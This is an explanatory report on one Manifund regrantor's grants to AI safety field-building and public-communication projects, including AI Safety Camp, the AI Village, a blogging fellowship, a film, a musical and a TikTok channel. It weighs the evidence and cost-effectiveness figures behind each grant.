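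A commenter who also liked Elmore's work objected to this use of evidence. The commenter doubted that Chen knew much about her earlier work at Harvard and thought that starting a fundraiser was almost no evidence of whether she would succeed. The commenter was especially uncomfortable with one-sided praise in a post that asked readers for money. Chen called this a "weird nitpick" and said he had given a subjective opinion based on her application and other things he knew. He expected that a year later people would be happy to have funded her. The commenter expected her mostly to fail, because most advocacy fails, and predicted that Chen would still think the grant had been reasonable.

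Elmore partly agreed with her critic. She was proud of her research but did not think it had been unusually influential. Another reader warned that hype made them less willing to trust Manifund's recommendations, because they could not tell how much to discount them. Readers could judge Chen's comment on AI Safety Camp much more easily, because he stated his doubts and said how little he knew.

The newsletter praised Elmore as an organiser but did not argue for a moratorium, so it does not show that Chen later changed his mind. He was also one of the regrantors who funded her campaign, despite his unease about pausing AI.

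### The cost of a new researcher

The camp's best-known figure for its own value is $12,000 to $30,000 for each new AI safety researcher. It comes from Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, which the camp's organisers commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research. The calculation is simple:

cost per new researcher = yearly budget ÷ (participants × share who become researchers)

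Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year, of whom 5% to 10% would become researchers. They used budgets of $60,000 for a bare version of the camp and $300,000 for a full one.

| Yearly budget | If 5% become researchers | If 10% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

The range the camp quotes leaves out the best and worst cases. With them, the estimate runs from $6,000 to $60,000. The estimate also depends on only five survey respondents who said the camp had been pivotal in their move into AI safety. One of them, Gavin Leech, co-founded Arb.

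Arb disclosed that its directors had attended the camp and that the organisers could comment on a draft. The lead investigator, Sam Holton, worked independently of them. A more basic problem is that the conversion rate comes from past camps, and Habryka rejected using past camps to predict the results of later ones. Holton wanted to repeat the analysis on a single large edition of the camp with one format and one level of selection.

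Kwa objected that a few researchers do most of the valuable work, so counting people is misleading. The camp's own figures fit his description. In the 11th-edition proposal, Ellen and his colleagues listed about $1.4 million in later grants to projects that had started at the camp. About two-thirds went to two projects, one on policy for high-risk AI and the other the attempt to prove that AGI is uncontrollable, which Ellen now leads. Linsefors accepted that the distribution is uneven and said the camp had produced some very successful people, but she could not tell how many of them would have succeeded anyway.

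### The next two editions

The 11th-edition fundraiser had reached $45,115 by early 2026, of which Chen's $1,000 was about 2%. Most of the money came from two other gifts. According to Ellen, donations stood at $7,980, barely half the minimum, before somebody gave $12,020, which brought the total to exactly $20,000. A gift of $20,000 then brought it to exactly $40,000, the level for a full edition. The donor of the $12,020 was probably aiming for a round total and would have given $1,000 more if Chen had given nothing. Chen's comment may have mattered more than his money, but it is hard to tell whether it helped or hurt the fundraiser. Some donors will be reassured when a co-founder of the website donates and then lists his doubts, and others will be put off.

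The edition ran from January to April 2026. *AI Safety Camp 11* lists 27 projects, slightly more than the 25 the organisers had promised at $40,000. About five of them were campaigns or research aimed at stopping AI or opposing the companies that build it, about the same share as before. One of these recruited organisers for Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Another team planned to use Neuronpedia, the site Chen had backed in 2023, to collect thousands of diagrams of how a language model reaches its answers. AI agents would then search the diagrams for recurring patterns.

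There is little public evidence of what these teams achieved. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, which the organisers published in September 2025, reports papers, follow-up grants and moves into full-time safety work from the tenth edition. They don't seem to have published a similar list for the 11th edition. One participant, Erik Leklem, wrote on Ellen's next fundraising page that the camp had played a big part in his decision to leave a career in the US government for AI safety.

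For the 12th edition, the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations dollar for dollar until the end of March 2026. Ellen's account shows one gift of $40,000 and four small ones, totaling $40,290. If the fund matched all of it, the camp would have about $80,000, nearly two-thirds of the $126,000 it had budgeted for basic costs. The last two editions began in January, so the 12th probably has no results yet.

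Chen apparently did not make another significant donation to the camp. None of the small gifts was larger than $100, and Manifund's index lists no regrant from him to the camp up to June 2026. In March 2026 he granted Safe AI Germany, which also tries to bring people into the field, five times what he had given the camp, but he does not seem to have explained the difference.

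## Writing, forecasting and film about AI

In 2025, Chen spent little on training newcomers and gave most of his grant money to people who explain AI to the public. He made six grants to such people, all between April and August, totaling about $33,000. That is more than half of what he gave to AI projects in the cycle ending June 2026, according to Manifund's index.

| Project | Chen's grant | Raised on Manifund | Largest grant by another regrantor |
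|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest | $10,000 | About $98,000 | Joel Becker, about $72,000 |
| Asterisk blogging fellowship | $10,000 | $70,000 | Neel Nanda, $60,000 |
| AI 2027 team | $5,000 | $35,600 | Nanda and Ryan Kidd, $5,000 each |
| *Out of This Box*, a musical | About $3,000 | $16,905 by June 2025 | Kidd, about $7,000 |
| Film on gradual disempowerment | $2,500 | $100,000 | Gavin Leech, $97,480 |
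| AI safety TikTok channel | About $2,000 | At least $12,400 | Nanda, $8,000 |

### AI Digest and the AI Village

AI Digest makes interactive web pages that let readers try out what AI systems can do. It belongs to Sage, a charity that also builds forecasting tools. AI Digest asked for a year's budget from May 2025 in *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*. It needed $0.8 million to carry on with three people, $1.5 million to hire two more, or $2.3 million to grow faster.

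The team wanted to reach policy staff and the educated public, and it was wary of judging itself by page views. It gave a hypothetical example of success in which a White House aide uses one of its charts in a conversation that changes a senior official's mind. Page views wouldn't measure that, so the team collected anecdotes. For instance, the UK civil service used two of its pages in training materials, and a policy group showed congressional staff a video of the AI Village.

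The Village, which Chen called the Agent Village, is a long-running experiment. The team gave each of four leading AI models a computer, put them in a group chat with an open-ended goal, and left them running for hours every weekday while anyone could watch. The first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible, and the agents raised about $2,000.

Chen funded Sage mostly because of its team. He wrote that it was one of the few EA or AI safety organisations that "can ship great software products", and he had been a fan since Fatebook, its tool for recording predictions. He liked the Village for showing AI capabilities in "a fun, wholesome way". He also thought the team was still looking for "product-market-fit", meaning that it had good products but not yet one its audience really wanted. He had judged Neuronpedia in much the same way two years earlier.

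Becker hardly mentioned the software. He wanted his money to go to the Village and was less excited about the rest of AI Digest, which he thought other funders were less likely to neglect. He found it "crazy" that AI systems were close to saturating the hard technical benchmarks but could not carry out basic experiments, and he thought the Village could help explain why. He said it was not yet doing this well, because the sample was tiny and nobody could tell how much the agents' failures were due to a poor set-up. Nanda, by contrast, praised the explainers, especially one on how fast AI is improving. He gave only a token $5,000 because the budget was large and he would have wanted to study the team's finances before giving more.

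Others funded the team directly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who advises the Village and co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, gave $100,000. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Kokotajlo (2025) called it a qualitative benchmark of what agents can do, and tend to do, in the real world. One objection in the comments was that a public test of capabilities does harm by default, because AI companies can train their models to do better on it. Another was that $4 million a year, a figure well above anything in AI Digest's own budget, would be a lot to spend on such a test.

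The Village was still running in April 2026, when an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that the group would mark its first anniversary by raising money for Doctors Without Borders. The newer models raised less than the old ones. On day 371, an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro reported $115 from three supporters. Shoshannah Tekofsky, who works on AI Digest, wrote about the result in a post called "More capable AI, less money raised". PulseAugur's *AI agents raise less money for charity despite increased capabilities* summarises her post. The result is surprising, but Becker's complaint about sample size applies in full because there were only two fundraisers. They were a year apart and used different agents, and the second was no longer a novelty.

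Chen's $10,000 would have covered four or five days of AI Digest's smallest budget, $0.8 million. Open Philanthropy's *Sage AI explainers* records an earlier grant of $550,000, and AI Digest expected Open Philanthropy to cover most or all of the $0.8 million this time. If it did, the regrantors' money went mainly toward growth.

### The Asterisk fellowship

Asterisk magazine's editors had noticed that conversations about AI in offices and coworking spaces were better than what people published. AI policy organisations also kept asking them to recommend writers, and they had none to suggest. They proposed a remote ten-week programme for people who know some AI subject well but are uncomfortable writing in public. Each fellow would write three blog posts, attend two meetings a week and get help from editors and from mentors such as the blogger Scott Alexander. Of the $70,000, $40,000 would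 pay Avital Morris, a researcher who had taught writing to graduate students, to develop and run the programme, and the other $30,000 was for stipends.

Open Philanthropy had paid for most of Asterisk's earlier programmes. The editors came to Manifund because they didn't want their fellows to seem too close to any one funder.

Chen called getting people to blog about transformative AI "a straightforwardly good idea", and he thought the subject had room for many more good blogs than already existed. He admired nearly everything Asterisk published and considered the magazine one of the biggest successes in public communication to come out of EA and adjacent communities. He also thought that producing writers mattered at least as much as producing writing. His interest in the programme was practical as well as charitable, because Manifund itself, he said, had struggled to find people who could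 write clearly about the projects it funds.

Chen made the first offer, but it would not have been enough on its own because Asterisk had set a minimum of $40,000. Nanda then gave $60,000, exactly the amount still needed to reach the full goal.

Nanda's comment describes more checking than Chen's. He had discussed the plans with Clara Collier, Asterisk's editor, and compared them with demanding online programmes he had run. He also knew several people who were keen to take part and whom he wanted to see writing more. He considered whether other funders had looked at the project and declined, and was satisfied that they had just overlooked it. Since he was excited to fund the fellowship fully and open to giving more, he would probably have paid the last $10,000 too. Chen's earlier offer may have helped, but Nanda did not say that it had influenced him.

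The call for applications, *AI Blogging Fellowship* (2025), offered 15 places. More than 900 people applied, according to Reletter's *Asterisk AI Fellows*, a listing of the fellowship's newsletter. The first fellows came from as far apart as Hawaii and Dubai and planned to write about subjects including law, China, biosecurity, robotics and military affairs. The number of applications is good evidence for Chen's hunch that many more people could be blogging about AI. Asterisk doesn't seem to have published figures on how many fellows kept writing after the programme or who reads them. Manifund's *Asterisk Magazine* page shows that the magazine didn't withdraw the $70,000 until months after applications had closed, so it presumably met the early costs from other funds.

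### The AI 2027 team

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed story of how AI could develop into superintelligence within a few years. About a million people visited the story's website in the first weeks. In the Manifund proposal *AI forecasting and policy research by the AI 2027 team*, Vollmer asked for $500,000 toward a funding gap of $1.9 million to $4.7 million. The team planned more forecasts, policy recommendations and tabletop exercises. The exercises are four-hour games in which 8 to 14 players take roles such as the US president or the head of an AI company.

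Chen had seen an early version of the scenario and was "a bit unimpressed", because too many people seemed to have worked on the writing and design. The finished version changed his mind, and he said it had shaped how he thought about the next few years. He gave the money because he had confidence in the team. He expected larger funders to support them amply, but thought independent donations were still useful for diversifying their funding.

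He also wrote that the team already had plenty of researchers and might do better to hire people who can produce good material for a wide audience. He suggested turning the tabletop exercise, which needs an expert in the room, into a web game or a board game. Jonas Vollmer, the project's chief operating officer, replied that both were on its list of possible projects. Nanda, who gave the same amount and also called it a token, suggested hiring someone with experience of policy and lobbying.

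Chen called his $5,000 "a small personal donation", but Manifund's index lists it as a regrant, so here too it is unclear whose money it was.

Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said on the podcast AXRP (episode 50, 2026) that the team chose a story because people find it more real than an abstract argument and are more likely to finish it. He thought this had largely worked. Chen made his grant after the scenario came out, so its success was a reason for the grant rather than a result of it.

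### A musical and a film

Chen gave about $3,000 to *Out of This Box*, a comedy about a start-up that builds the first superintelligence and names it Jean-Luc. He didn't explain why he funded it. In his only comments on the project's page, he answered a donor's question about how Manifund works and dealt with a duplicate post.

Kidd, who gave more, said he funded the show because he had found it hilarious and thought dark comedy could interest people in a subject that otherwise puts them off. He expected no large AI safety funder to start paying for plays, so his money was likely to make a difference. His reservations were that the same sum would have paid a safety researcher for about three weeks and that the show might appeal only to people already in the movement. He urged the producers to test it on outsiders and survey them.

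The show went ahead. The team booked two Berlin theatres for September 2025, and one viewer reported seeing it at an EA conference in the city that year. In 2026 it was screened at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Kidd's worry remains, since the conference and Lighthaven audiences were mostly insiders. Leon Lang commented in 2026 that he thought most insiders would enjoy the musical, but he was less sure about everyone else.

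Petr Salaba, a Czech director, proposed a feature film about gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of their future without a robot uprising, by handing one decision after another to AI in the economy, culture and politics. In his proposal, *Development of a Cautionary Tale Feature Film about Gradual Disempowerment*, he asked for $100,000 to $200,000 to write a script and prepare a pitch. Making the film would then cost about $2 million, and promoting and distributing it another $3 million to $5 million. Salaba said generative AI could cut production costs to about a twentieth of the usual amount.

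Chen offered $2,500. He liked the AI-generated films that Salaba had made with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and he pointed out that the general public watches far more video than AI safety people, who mostly write essays for each other. He guessed that Hollywood had been slow to try AI-generated film because its unions oppose it. He said he didn't give more because he was no expert on video, other donors would probably be keen, and Patel's ordinary filmed interviews were more popular than the AI-generated documentaries. He added that the whole plan was expensive and that this round would pay only for a demonstration.

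Leech had worked with Salaba on Patel's podcast, which he disclosed as a conflict of interest. From that work he could confirm, as Chen could not, that Salaba's methods were more than ten times cheaper than traditional production. He also trusted Salaba not to make the film manipulative, but had doubts about distribution and the schedule. Leech eventually covered the rest of the $100,000 minimum, so without Chen's offer he would have had to contribute another $2,500.

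The film fell behind schedule, as Chen had worried it would. Salaba had planned to release it in the third quarter of 2026, but that summer he wrote in his updates on *Seductive Machines and Human Agency*, its working title, that he was finishing pre-production and hoped for a release in early 2027. The script was causing the delay. He wanted an entertaining science-fiction film that also offers some hope, which he thought was far harder to make than a nihilistic horror film. By the autumn the film was still unfinished, but he had a new pitch to show at a German festival.

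### TikTok and the price of a minute

Every day, Michaël Trazzi posted short clips from interviews with people such as Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman, so he needed no script. In *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions*, Trazzi (2025) asked for $2,000 a week to do this full time.

Marcus Abramovitch, the regrantor who had backed Joseph Bloom, objected to paying the equivalent of $100,000 a year for reposting clips. He was confident that students or people in poorer countries could achieve four or five times as much for the same money. Trazzi answered that he spent five or six hours a day looking for clips, before any editing, and that few people understand both AI and short video. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI, agreed that the work took a lot of skill.

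Chen sided with Trazzi on pay. He gave a small amount because of Trazzi's record, above all a documentary about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Chen had also helped fund the documentary, and was "very sympathetic" to treating the new grant as a retroactive one for it, although Trazzi said he wasn't trying to recoup anything. Chen doubted whether clips of other people's interviews add much. He also thought people in EA too often look for one right answer about cost-effectiveness when they could let many projects go ahead.

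In the first four weeks of the grant, Trazzi's clips got 5 million views on TikTok and YouTube, half of his most optimistic target for 20 weeks. His TikTok following rose from about 2,000 to 18,000. One clip of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, got 1.2 million of those views.

A month after the argument over pay, Abramovitch published an attempt to settle such questions with numbers. He and Chen had worked on it together, as a first step toward a version of GiveWell, the charity evaluator, for AI safety. Abramovitch (2025), in *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, measured each channel in quality-adjusted viewer-minutes:

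adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

*Qa* is the value of the audience, where a random person from anywhere in the world scores 1. *Qf* combines how important the message is with how well the video conveys it, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber. *Qm* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the evaluator agrees with the message. Abramovitch divided the result by the cost of the channel, including the creator's unpaid time and subtracting revenue. Good channels scored 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, before adjusting for quality.

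Trazzi's TikTok channel shows how the sum works and how fragile it is. By his count, people watched 4.15 million minutes between mid-June and early September 2025. Abramovitch put the cost at $26,000, for 13 weeks at $2,000:

4,150,000 ÷ 26,000 ≈ 160 minutes per dollar

Abramovitch gave the channel an overall quality weight of 0.1, which leaves 16 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, barely better than paying strangers to watch. Trazzi proposed 3 × 0.45 × 0.75, or about 1.0, which leaves 160 minutes per dollar, about as good as the leading channels.

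Trazzi mainly objected to the data. Abramovitch had originally estimated the viewing time from the number of views, which gave 18 minutes per dollar before any quality adjustment, about a ninth of the corrected figure. Abramovitch said he had asked for the actual viewing time and received only view counts. Trazzi said the request had come on the day of publication, when he was away from his computer. Abramovitch replied that the weights were meant to be subjective and that readers could enter their own in his spreadsheet. He still thought people scrolling through clips were a much less valuable audience.

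Another commenter objected to counting minutes, because a person's first minute on a subject probably matters more than the hundredth. Trazzi's TikTok channel ranked first by views per dollar, with six times as many as the next. Abramovitch answered that people rarely act on a one-minute video, and that value rises almost in proportion to time watched. That is plausible, but he had no data on what viewers did afterwards, so his finding that short videos are poor value depends heavily on his choice to count minutes.

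Miles then reported that the estimate for his channel was too low by a factor of more than 12, mainly because it overstated his funding and left out his videos for another channel, Computerphile. Chen pointed out that the cost was meant to include years of unpaid work, which accounts for part of the gap. Chen had said that it was "good to have some made-up numbers" and that he trusted the rankings more than the absolute values, but errors this large in single channels change the rankings too.

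Chen was surprised that a channel called AI in Context scored well despite spending more than $100,000 on one video, as he might have guessed that many cheap videos would be the best value. In his introduction to the estimate in Manifund's newsletter, *The Fox Says*, he wrote that the charity might do more with video, perhaps through a fellowship at Mox. Mox later ran an eight-week fellowship for eight video creators and invited Salaba as a visiting fellow.
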